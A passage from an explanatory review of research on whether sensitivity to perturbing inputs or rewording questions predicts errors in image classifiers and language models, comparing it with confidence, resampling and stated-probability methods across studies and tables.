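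After an initial calibration, the margin can replace the perturbations, so each new image needs only one run. Kalita and Singh perturbed 1,000 unlabelled images, measured how far the logits moved, and used this to set the minimum margin a new image needed to pass. The method guarantees that at most 5% of images will pass and still flip, if the new images resemble the first 1,000. On average, 23% of images passed, and only 0.02% passed and flipped. The classifiers were right on 98.9% of the images that passed and 82.6% of the others.

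### When confidence is misleading

The argument fails when something in the image inflates the classifier's confidence. Noise can do this, and ordinary photographs may already contain it. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that the classifiers' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. A score based on blurring alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

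But a user would have to know that noise was the problem, because the combined score did worse than the margin on images that were already blurred. The researchers also trained a detector to weigh stability and confidence together. Stability improved the detector's AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled images with the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 when the data included every kind of corruption except noise.

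Stability was least informative on the retinal scans, where its AUROC was 0.616. One network got 37% of the scans wrong but kept its label on 91% of the altered copies. The 91% is slightly inflated because the two-degree rotation left these tiny images unchanged. The network correctly labelled only 12% of the scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as its other labels. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans, so the network had learned to predict them too rarely.

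To test whether scarce training examples could produce such stable errors, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set. The error rate on birds and cats rose from 23% to 91%, while the share of their altered copies whose predicted label changed rose only from 13% to 18%. This pattern is expected from the geometry when a model's boundary is far from the true one. A developer who monitored only label changes would have seen little sign that the model now misclassified most birds and cats.

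### Choosing which images to label

Software testers may have many unlabelled images and money to label only a few, so they want to start with those the classifier probably got wrong. One approach ranks images by how often the prediction changes when the tester slightly alters the image or the model.

Confidence is hard to beat as a predictor of a classifier's errors. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 models to compare ranking methods. The probability of the predicted label did as well as a purpose-built score that beat methods based on which of the network's internal units an image activates. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, 2022) compared scores for detecting image classifiers' failures and found that plain confidence was the best overall. In *Failure Detection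 in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced scores consistently beat confidence across medical datasets. These comparisons show that confidence is a strong baseline, but they don't directly test ranking by flips.

Other information can produce a better ranking. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal representation of each test input with its representations of labelled training examples. Their method ranked errors better than 23 alternatives in 14 of 18 tests on images and text. It requires access to the network's internals and training data, but no perturbed copies of the input.

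### Rewording questions about an image

Researchers can also test models that answer questions about images by rewording the question and leaving the image unchanged. Khan and Fu (2024) did this in *Consistency and Uncertainty* with three such models, ALBEF, BLIP and the larger BLIP-2. After the model answered a question, a second model used the image and that answer to write up to five new questions that should have the same answer. Khan and Fu measured consistency by counting how many of the new questions the first model gave its original answer to.

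Many of the new questions were not true rewordings. For a picture of people eating a big sandwich, one was "why are the people hungry?" A different answer to that question would not indicate an error. The method could also hide errors, because the second model generates its questions from the first model's answer, and a question that assumes a wrong answer may lead the first model to repeat it. When Khan and Fu supplied the answer "unicorns" for a picture of surfers, the second model generated a question about what animals were in the water.

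Even so, on all three datasets that Khan and Fu used, answers were right more often when more of the new questions led to the same answer. The relation was weakest on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool such models.

The benefit over confidence is harder to judge. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, BLIP could answer 25% of the questions at a 20% error rate by answering only those it was most confident about. Among the questions with five consistent answers, about 40% of the dataset, it could answer 44% at the same error rate. That is about 18% of all the questions, less than the 25% it could answer using confidence alone. A looser filter, which drops only the answers that none of the new questions reproduced, would keep roughly 88% of the dataset. BLIP could answer 30% of those questions, or about 26% of the total, so the gain over confidence alone is at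 most slight.

On AdVQA, the strict filter failed even by the more generous measure. At an error rate of 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all questions but only 4% of those with five consistent answers.

Consistency can still be used when a model's probabilities aren't available, but it requires up to five more runs of the main model for each question, plus the runs that generate the new questions. Khan and Fu found that the model generating the questions can be much smaller than the model being checked. One with 200 million parameters could be used to identify risky answers from BLIP-2, which has 11 billion.

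## Question by question: do language models err where rewording changes their answer?

Language models make more errors on questions where rewording changes their answer. It is less clear whether sensitivity to rewording predicts errors better than measures that take less compute, such as the model's own confidence. For image classifiers, confidence predicted errors better than sensitivity to perturbation did, but an early study of language models found the opposite.

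### Rewording the instruction

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, two small open models from 2021, on ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They kept the text to be classified the same and changed the rest of the prompt in three ways. They replaced the instruction with others people had written for the same task, altered the original instruction automatically by paraphrasing it or dropping words, and reordered the worked examples.

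Before comparing the labels, they corrected for *label bias*, the tendency to favour one label whatever the text, which makes a model look more stable than it is. One correction divides each label's probability by its probability for a blank input. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 80% for a blank review and 75% for a real one. The corrected scores are 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 for "negative". The corrected label is "negative" because the real review made "positive" less likely than the blank one did, even though the raw label is still "positive".

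Chen and colleagues mainly used a related correction, which sorts the model's outputs into clusters and matches each cluster to a label. It raised measured sensitivity by 99% on average. With it, switching to another human-written instruction changed GPT-J's label 43% of the time and GPT-Neo's 50% of the time. Some of these switches also changed the question. The researchers' example of two instructions for one task pairs whether a review is positive with whether its writer would recommend the product, and the answer to the first can be yes when the answer to the second is no.

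Sensitive labels were wrong more often. Averaged over the ten tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of change. The strongest correlation is close in size to the 0.43 in the invented example, where half the flags were false alarms.

The correlations varied more by task than by kind of change. On DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries by type, they ran from −0.53 to −0.82. On WikiQA, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question, they ran from −0.36 to 0.04. A developer with a new task and no labels would not know which result to expect. The figures are also for errors in the corrected labels. Without the correction, a model with strong label bias would make many errors that no change of instruction reveals.

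The researchers then built SenSel, a method that abstains on the inputs where the model's label is most sensitive. They scored it by the quality of the remaining labels, averaged over different rates of abstention. When they measured sensitivity with human-written instructions, SenSel beat abstaining based on the model's confidence by an average of 4.1 points out of 100 on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. When they measured it by reordering the examples, which requires no new text, the gains were 3.0 and 1.4 points.

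This comparison favoured SenSel, because it measured confidence from one run of the model and sensitivity from several. With so few worked examples, a label's probability can depend heavily on which instruction is in the prompt. Averaging the probabilities over all the prompts would reduce this dependence and take the same amount of compute as SenSel. For image classifiers, such averages predicted errors better than label changes did.

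Chen and colleagues describe the two scores as complementary, because SenSel did better on the more sensitive tasks and confidence did better on the less sensitive ones. The correlations behind this claim, 0.28 and −0.17, are weak evidence because they come from only ten tasks.

### Rewording factual questions

In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) reworded the questions in PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions in 16 categories, such as occupations, capitals and film directors. Automatic paraphrasing sometimes changes a question's meaning, for example from who composed a song to who sang it, so they wrote three to ten templates by hand for each category. One template changed "What is Shozaburo Nakamura's occupation?" to "What job does Shozaburo Nakamura do?" and reworded the question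 in the same way for every other person in the category. In total, about 100 templates produced more than 104,000 rewordings.

Five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered every version, with random decoding turned off. The researchers measured consistency as the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of answers to a question. They also asked the original question ten times with random decoding and measured how similar those answers were. They then fitted a *logistic regression*, a formula that turns several measurements into a probability, here the probability *P* that the model answers the original question correctly:

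ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × consistency + *b*₂ × resampling agreement + *b*₃ × ln(popularity)

The formula includes popularity, measured by monthly views of the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, because models tend to be more accurate about famous people and places. Each category of question has its own *b* values. The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google, they also refitted the formula with some of the information removed. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted whether Flan-UL2's answer was right. The last column covers only the categories in which the model answered more than 10% of questions correctly.

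| Information used | All categories | Easier categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict an error) | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Consistency across rewordings | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Resampling agreement | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Both | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Both, with popularity and category | 91.5% | 82.9% |

Consistency was informative by itself, but resampling agreement did slightly better. Adding consistency to resampling agreement gained 1.0 percentage point across all categories and 1.2 in the easier ones. Popularity and category together added another 4.8 points in the easier categories, and neither requires further answers from the model.

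Within some categories, consistency under rewording had a larger estimated effect than agreement under resampling. For questions about capitals, raising consistency by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, with resampling agreement and popularity held fixed. The same increase in resampling agreement multiplied the odds by 2.3. For questions about a person's sport, the figures were 1.8 and 1.5. (The paper lists these numbers as coefficients, but its significance tests make sense only if they are odds ratios.) The margins of error overlap, so rewording may not be the stronger predictor here. But it clearly added information that resampling lacked, even though it used seven answers per question and resampling used ten.

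This was a favourable setting for testing whether rewording predicts errors, because people had written the templates and most of the questions had short, definite answers. The models were also weak. They answered between 9% and 22% of the questions correctly, so predicting an error on every question would have been right 78% to 91% of the time.

### When wrong answers agree

Questions about religion were an exception, as all five models answered them relatively consistently but were often wrong. The answers were probably consistent because there are only a few religions a model is likely to name, so its answers have few ways to differ.

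Suppose a model answers a random wording of a question correctly with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of *m* wrong answers, all equally likely. The agreement between two random wordings, again a sum of squares, is then

*c* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/*m*

A model might answer one question correctly with probability *p* = 0.9 and another with *p* = 0.1. If each question has 50 plausible wrong answers, agreement is 0.81 on the first and 0.03 on the second, which separates them clearly. If each has only one wrong answer, agreement is 0.82 on both and can't distinguish them. Consistency should therefore be most useful for questions with many plausible wrong answers, such as who directed an obscure film, and least useful for yes-or-no questions.

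Faulty questions may also have contributed. PopQA uses the wording "What is the religion of …?" for Boston College, the Swedes and the Assumption of Mary, as well as for individual people. A model could answer some of these reasonably and still fail to match the answer key.

How well rewording reveals errors seems to depend largely on whether a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B five wordings of each of 5,518 PopQA questions. It was wrong on all five wordings for 73% of the questions, right on all five for 11%, and right on some but not others for 16%. Rewording can reveal the errors in the first group only if the model gives different wrong answers to different wordings.

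On open-ended questions, a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, because several answers can be acceptable. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes this point about resampling, and it applies equally to rewording. If a model asked to name a French river answers "the Loire" to one wording and "the Rhône" to another, both answers are correct.

### Rewording as a way to recover hidden confidence

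Companies that sell access to a language model often withhold the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, proposed estimating confidence from rewordings instead. They gave the model ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question, took its most common answer and used that answer's share of the ten as the confidence. If the model answers B to seven of the rewordings, the method returns B with a confidence of 70%.

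They also gave a theoretical reason why this might work. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *m* be the logarithm of the odds the model gives the first answer at an average wording. The probability of the first answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)). Each rewording shifts the log-odds by a random amount, and the model picks the first answer whenever the result is above zero. If the shifts follow a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, the share of rewordings that get the first answer is also 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)). When *m* is 2, both are about 88%. Counting answers across rewordings therefore recovers the hidden probability.

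Larger shifts bring the share closer to one half. Doubling the shifts lowers the share for *m* = 2 to 73%. That can be an improvement, because language models are often overconfident. But it doesn't help identify errors, because a question with a higher *m* still gets a higher share. Under this theory, rewording could rank answers better than the model's own probability only because it averages over several wordings, or because some questions produce larger shifts than others.

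In the experiments, rewording predicted the model's errors better than its probabilities did. The researchers used ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They tried four styles of rewording, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with extra detail. The table gives AUROCs, with the range over the four styles in the last column.

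| Model and questions | Model's own probability | Resampling | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.741 | 0.600 | 0.817–0.847 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.818 | 0.695 | 0.931–0.953 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.705 | 0.636 | 0.796–0.837 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.621 | 0.602 | 0.626–0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.779 | 0.730 | 0.818–0.831 |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.642 | 0.617 | 0.678–0.721 |
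| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Challenge | 0.669 | 0.753 | 0.697–0.784 |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Easy | 0.763 | 0.865 | 0.814–0.893 |
| Llama-2-13B, OpenBookQA | 0.650 | 0.720 | 0.676–0.730 |

Rewording beat resampling by a wide margin on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-13B, the largest of the three models, rewording did worse than resampling in nine of the twelve combinations of style and question set.

These gains are hard to interpret because the rewording scores predict whether the most common answer to the *rewordings* is right, not whether the model's answer to the original question is. The most common answer was usually less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B answered 74% of the original questions correctly, but its most common answer to the expanded versions was right only 60% of the time. Some rewordings had probably damaged the question. For example, one question asked where food first undergoes chemical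 change, and the correct answer was saliva in the mouth. The expanded version mentioned "enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options began with "Enzymes".

Rewording that damages a question can raise the AUROC. If four rewordings out of ten lead to the same wrong answer and the other six give scattered answers, the method returns that wrong answer with only 40% confidence. The error is easy to flag, but the model might have answered the original question correctly. The *Brier score* accounts for this lost accuracy because it penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. Yang and colleagues found that the best style of rewording had a better Brier score than the model's own probabilities in only two of nine cases.

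### Confident mistakes

Rewording would be most useful if it exposed errors that a model makes with high confidence. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is 17 years older. Five more answers sampled from the same question would all be "No" about two times in three. But two of four rewordings changed the answer to "Yes", with probabilities of 83% and 94%.

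The researchers' method, also called SPUQ, asks a language model for several paraphrases of a question in a single request and collects an answer to each. The method's confidence in the original answer is the average of how closely the other answers match it, with more weight on paraphrases closer to the original question. This weighting limits the effect of bad paraphrases. In the Jay-Z example, the confidence was 0.50.

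SPUQ can also raise the randomness of decoding. Across five models from OpenAI and Google and four sets of questions, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by about half compared with other methods. Changes in wording and in randomness both contributed.

A method can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without getting better at finding errors. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a confidence of 95% in every answer. Replacing each 95% with 70% closes the gap, but a user still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Rewording may also expose a confident error in one vivid example but few such errors overall. For image classifiers, Kalita and Singh found that label changes were useless for picking out errors among high-confidence answers. The nearest equivalent for language models is a regression by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found a small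 benefit beyond resampling.

### Results on newer models

The studies described so far used models that are now old. Some newer studies of rewording report only average scores, so we can't tell whether the questions whose answers changed were the ones the models had got wrong before the rewording. For example, Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on reworded medical exam questions and found slightly lower average scores.

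Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more useful test. It compares 24 ways of predicting a model's errors without access to its internal probabilities. The four models were OpenAI's small reasoning model GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All of them wrote out their reasoning before answering. Three of the question sets were open-ended: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and CoQA (conversations about a passage of text). Each model answered 500 questions from each set.

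One of the rival methods was *semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced. It draws several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. If a share *s*₁ of the answers falls in the first group, *s*₂ in the second and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + …)

Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while three answers of "Paris" and two of "Lyon" give 0.67. Another resampling method, SelfCheckGPT, checks whether each extra answer supports the model's main answer.

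Rewording and resampling predicted errors almost equally well. SPUQ, which used the original question and four rewordings, had an average AUROC of 0.776. The resampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.761 and 0.783 with five samples each. All three were tested on the same answers, which the models gave to the original questions with almost no randomness, so the results concern errors on unperturbed inputs. A second rewording method, from *Inv-Entropy* (2025), scored 0.756, slightly below semantic entropy, although it had beaten semantic entropy in most of that paper's own tests.

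The results differ between the question sets that make up the averages. SPUQ scored higher than SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA (0.803 against 0.782) but lower on CoQA (0.728 against 0.763). CoQA's questions come from conversations and often depend on what came before, so they may be harder to reword without changing their meaning. On GPT-5-mini, SPUQ did better than all ten other sampling methods on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA. This is the study's most favorable result for rewording, but GPT-5-mini made only about 58 errors on TriviaQA, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

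Wang and Zhang ran SPUQ with high randomness, so some of the disagreement among its answers would have appeared without any rewording. Their results show that rewording and random decoding together predict errors on unperturbed inputs for fairly recent models, including a reasoning model. The results don't separate out the effect of rewording, so they are not a new measurement of the correlation that Chen and colleagues found. The four models are also well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

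### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence. The best method of this kind in Wang and Zhang's comparison was to ask for several candidate answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. A model might give Paris 62%, London 18%, Berlin 5% and "None of the above" 15%. This method used a single request per question and reached an average AUROC of 0.771, about the same as SPUQ.

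GPT-5-mini was especially good at judging its own answers. One request gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.769 for SPUQ. On the other three models, SPUQ scored 0.002 to 0.042 higher. If stronger models generally judge their own answers better, the case for rewording will weaken as models improve, but one model is little evidence for that.

Repeating the request five times and averaging the stated probabilities raised the overall AUROC from 0.771 to 0.825. Averaging the probabilities was therefore more useful than checking whether the answer changed across the five attempts.

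Changes to the prompt can still contribute to such a score. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC in the study, at 0.826. It asks the question under several instructions that push the model towards caution or boldness, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of consistency, one for the confidence and one for the answers. Wang and Zhang did not report how much each part contributed.

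Another option is to ask the model follow-up questions about its answer. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) shows the model its own answer, asks questions such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and feeds the probability of "yes" for each into a simple classifier that predicts whether the answer is right. The follow-ups can run at the same time and each needs only one word of output, so adding more takes little extra time or computation. But training the classifier requires labelled answers, and some companies withhold the probability of "yes".

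BSDetector, a simpler method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, prompts the model to label its answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, and combines that label with the agreement among resampled answers. Its AUROC was 0.776, no better than that of SelfCheckGPT, which uses only resampling.

The approach that takes the least computation is to predict errors from the question alone, without further requests to the main model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on two open models, Llama and Mistral. A text classifier trained on labelled examples was better than untrained measures of how specific a wording is at predicting which wordings the models would answer correctly.

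### Counting the requests

Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of extra rewordings levels off at about five. Testing an answer with five rewordings takes seven requests, counting one for the original answer, one to write the rewordings and five to answer them. Checking each rewording separately for a change in meaning would bring the total to twelve. Resampling five times takes six requests, including the original answer, because there are no rewordings to write or check.

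Other designs need more or fewer requests. Yang and colleagues used ten rewordings, and their prompt produces one at a time, so each question takes about 20 requests. Chen and colleagues reworded an instruction that every input shares. A developer who does the same can write five new instructions, check them by hand and reuse them for every input, so each input takes six requests. Rabinovich and colleagues' templates can also be reused, but only for questions that follow a fixed pattern.

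The table gives this count for each method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, along with its average AUROC on the open-ended questions. The count for SPUQ assumes that a single request produces all the rewordings. For methods that draw five random answers, the count also includes the main answer being checked.

| Method | Requests per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, once | 1 | 0.771 |
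| The same, averaged over five answers | 5 | 0.825 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.783 |
| BSDetector | 7 | 0.776 |
| SPUQ | 7 | 0.776 |

Counting requests understates the difference in compute for reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before each answer. Stating a few probabilities adds only a line to an answer the model is already producing, while each rewording requires a complete new chain of reasoning. Writing the rewordings takes little compute by comparison, and a smaller model can do it.

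A developer could save money by rewording only the questions on which the model reports low confidence. At 10,000 questions a day, checking every answer with SPUQ would take 70,000 requests. Checking only the least confident fifth would reduce the total to 22,000. But the Jay-Z error would go unchecked, because the model's reported confidence in that answer was 92%.

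## Across models: are the more sensitive ones less accurate?

Among reasonably capable models, the more accurate ones usually change their answers less often when someone perturbs the input. Part of this relation follows from arithmetic, and it can vanish or reverse when the comparison includes very weak models. It is also too loose to distinguish models of similar accuracy.

### How accuracy limits sensitivity

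When a model changes its answer after a question is reworded, at least one of the two answers is wrong. So the share of answers that change can't exceed the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the rewordings. A model that gets 5% of the originals and 7% of the rewordings wrong can change its answer on at most 12% of the questions. For a model that gets 60% of each wrong, the sum is 120%, so it doesn't limit how many answers can change.

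An accurate model therefore has to be steady, but a weak one is steady only if it repeats its wrong answers. If the weak models in a comparison give wrong answers that change with the wording, sensitivity will fall as accuracy rises, even if the strong models have no special ability to cope with rewording. If each weak model gives the same wrong answer however a question is worded, the relation can disappear.

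### Image classifiers

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet classifiers on the standard ImageNet test set and seven others. Those seven included sketches, blurred photographs, and photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

The researchers rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and in a separate test removed its colour. They scored the result with a measure they call *effective invariance*. If *p* is the classifier's confidence in its label for the original image and *q* is its confidence in its label for the altered one, then

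effective invariance = √(*p* × *q*) if the two labels are the same, and 0 if they differ

A classifier that classifies a photograph as "cat" with 90% confidence and the rotated copy as "cat" with 40% confidence scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. If it classifies the rotated copy as "dog", it scores 0. A classifier's overall score is its average over all the images, and computing it requires no labels.

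The more accurate classifiers had higher scores. For rotation, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.915 on the main test sets. For colour removal, it was 0.900 on the standard test set, 0.868 on a re-collected version of it and 0.940 on a set of paintings and other artistic renditions. On the two hardest sets, where 83 of the classifiers got less than 20% of the images right, the correlations were still above 0.88. Deng and colleagues calculated these figures using the log-odds of accuracy, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. They also found correlations above 0.9 for rotation among 90 classifiers of small CIFAR-10 photographs.

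Effective invariance also rises with confidence, so these correlations don't reflect sensitivity alone. Deng and colleagues compared it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much all the predicted probabilities change. A larger divergence means a more sensitive classifier, so it should correlate negatively with accuracy if more sensitive classifiers are less accurate. The correlation was −0.861 on the standard test set, but between −0.30 and +0.13 on three others. The correlation between effective invariance and accuracy stayed above 0.9 on all four.

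The divergence fails on hard images because classifiers spread their probability over many labels. If a classifier gives "cat" 12% and "dog" 11% on the original image, and the reverse on the rotated copy, the divergence is close to zero although the label has changed. A classifier that is unsure about everything can therefore appear very insensitive to perturbation.

The researchers also tested the two components of effective invariance separately. On the standard test set, both the share of unchanged labels and the average confidence rose clearly with accuracy. On the harder sets, confidence alone predicted accuracy poorly, and effective invariance did better than unchanged labels alone. For single images, by contrast, confidence contained nearly all the useful information. A likely reason is that overconfidence matters more in comparisons between models. If a classifier is overconfident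 on every image, its confidence can still rank its own answers well, but its average confidence will make it look better than a less confident classifier.

Training data could explain much of the correlation. Fifty of the classifiers were trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains, and they tended to be both steadier and more accurate. Models can also be steady by design, and Deng and colleagues point out that a network built to ignore rotation might not fit the pattern. They also examined 14 versions of one network trained on heavily altered images. These followed the overall trend on the standard photographs but not on those chosen for their difficulty.

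Researchers can also use the same score to compare how well a single classifier does on different test sets. Deng and colleagues measured the accuracy and effective invariance of three classifiers on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. For each classifier, the correlation between the two was above 0.93. A developer could use the score to notice that a model has become less accurate on new data before anyone has labelled that data.

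### Weak language models that never change their answers

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. A model was consistent on a question if it chose the same one of four options all six times. On average, models were consistent on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

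Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was +0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

The weakest models probably account for much of the negative correlation. Six of them scored about 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25% on six benchmarks. No two differed by more than a point on any benchmark, and four had identical scores throughout. These models probably all chose the same option on every question and so got the same questions right, since models that tried to work out each answer would hardly match so closely. Lunardi and colleagues don't report this, so it is an inference from the scores. The sample reply in their prompt was the number 1, which the models may have repeated.

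If these models always choose the same option, they are real examples of the model that answers "no" to everything. They would be perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that small models understand too little of a question to react to its wording, but add that this doesn't explain why the models whose answers changed least were also the most often wrong. Always choosing one option would explain both the consistency and the errors.

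The positive correlation of +0.79 also calls for caution because it comes from only eight or nine models. Each data point is one model on one benchmark, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between benchmarks rather than between models. The larger models generally scored lowest on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and models were also least consistent on it.

Looking at one benchmark at a time avoids that problem. For each of their 13 models on each benchmark, Faghih and colleagues report accuracy on the original wordings and the share of questions on which the model's grade varied across wordings. The table shows the correlation between these two figures across the models, calculated from the published results.

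| Benchmark | Lowest and highest accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with varying grades |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63%, 95% | −0.98 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 30%, 96% | −0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 17%, 76% | −0.83 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0%, 38% | +0.11 |

The relation between sensitivity and accuracy is almost perfect on GSM8K, where most of the models got more than 80% of questions right, leaving little room for variation. There is no relation on SimpleQA, where every model got most questions wrong or declined to answer them. The three steadiest models there each got fewer than 1% of the questions right, and at least two of them mostly declined to answer. A change from one wrong answer to another also leaves the grade the same, so a model that is nearly always wrong looks steadier than it is.

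Six of the 13 models are different sizes of Qwen 3 and four come from OpenAI, so the models are not independent evidence. Within the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate and less sensitive to wording, and that letting a model reason at length had the same effects. Size and reasoning could therefore produce the correlation even if sensitivity to wording causes none of the errors.

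### Easy tasks or robust models?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust to prompt changes as they master a task. They suggest that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately.

The researchers gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of typographical noise (including none) and two levels of randomness in decoding. They defined robustness as the share of questions on which all 24 answers agreed. This is a strict test because one differing answer is enough to fail it, and random decoding could cause some of those differences.

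Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, a correlation of about 0.96. But this figure pools 54 combinations of a model and a dataset, and about 87% of the variance in the paper's table of accuracies is between datasets, with only 13% between models on the same dataset. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 97% on IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. The 92.4% is therefore mainly evidence that models answer more consistently on easier tasks. That could help a company decide which tasks to automate, but it is much less useful for choosing a model.

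Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset could differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy. The larger model gave the same answer all 24 times on 78% of the questions, compared with 56% for the smaller one. With 100 questions, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Estimating accuracy from robustness would have made the larger model seem far more accurate than the smaller one.

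To test whether arithmetic could explain their results, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated a random baseline. They assumed that a model has the same, independent chance of answering correctly in every configuration. If that chance is 97%, the probability that all 24 answers are right is 0.97²⁴, or about 0.48, and at 80% it falls below 0.01. The models did far better than the baseline. On IMDB, for example, they were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with a baseline of 33% to 54%.

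Models easily exceed this baseline because real errors cluster on particular questions. Suppose a model always classifies 94% of the reviews correctly and guesses at random on the other 6%. Its accuracy is 97%, and its robustness is about 94%, almost twice the baseline. A model exceeds the baseline as long as it is more likely to err on some questions than on others. If it instead gave the same wrong answer to 3% of the reviews in every configuration and got the rest right, its accuracy would still be 97%, but its robustness would be 100%.

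With 24 configurations, accuracy places only a weak arithmetic limit on robustness. At 97% accuracy, each configuration gets 3% of the questions wrong, so at most 24 × 3%, or 72%, of the questions can have an error in any configuration. At least 28% must therefore have the same answer in all 24. Robustness can be anywhere from 28% to 100%, depending on how the errors are distributed, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. The two gpt-oss models illustrate how wide this range is.

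### Comparing models after allowing for accuracy

*Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues) removes much of the arithmetic link by reporting what share of the total variation in a model's results is due to wording.

A more accurate model's grades can change less often with rewording even when wording accounts for the same share of their variation. For a model with accuracy *a*, the total variation is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.21 at 70%. If wording accounts for half of it in both models, the wording parts are 0.045 and 0.105. The chance that two random versions of a question get different grades is twice the wording part, or 9% for the stronger model and 21% for the weaker one.

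Measured this way, larger open models were not clearly more robust. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the six open models, which ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than a quarter. Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness can't be inferred from average performance. Their conclusion is compatible with the strong correlations in other studies, because those studies didn't remove the effect of accuracy. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording may be random.

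The loss of accuracy under perturbation was also only loosely related to a model's overall strength. The table shows the average loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most damaging perturbation of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
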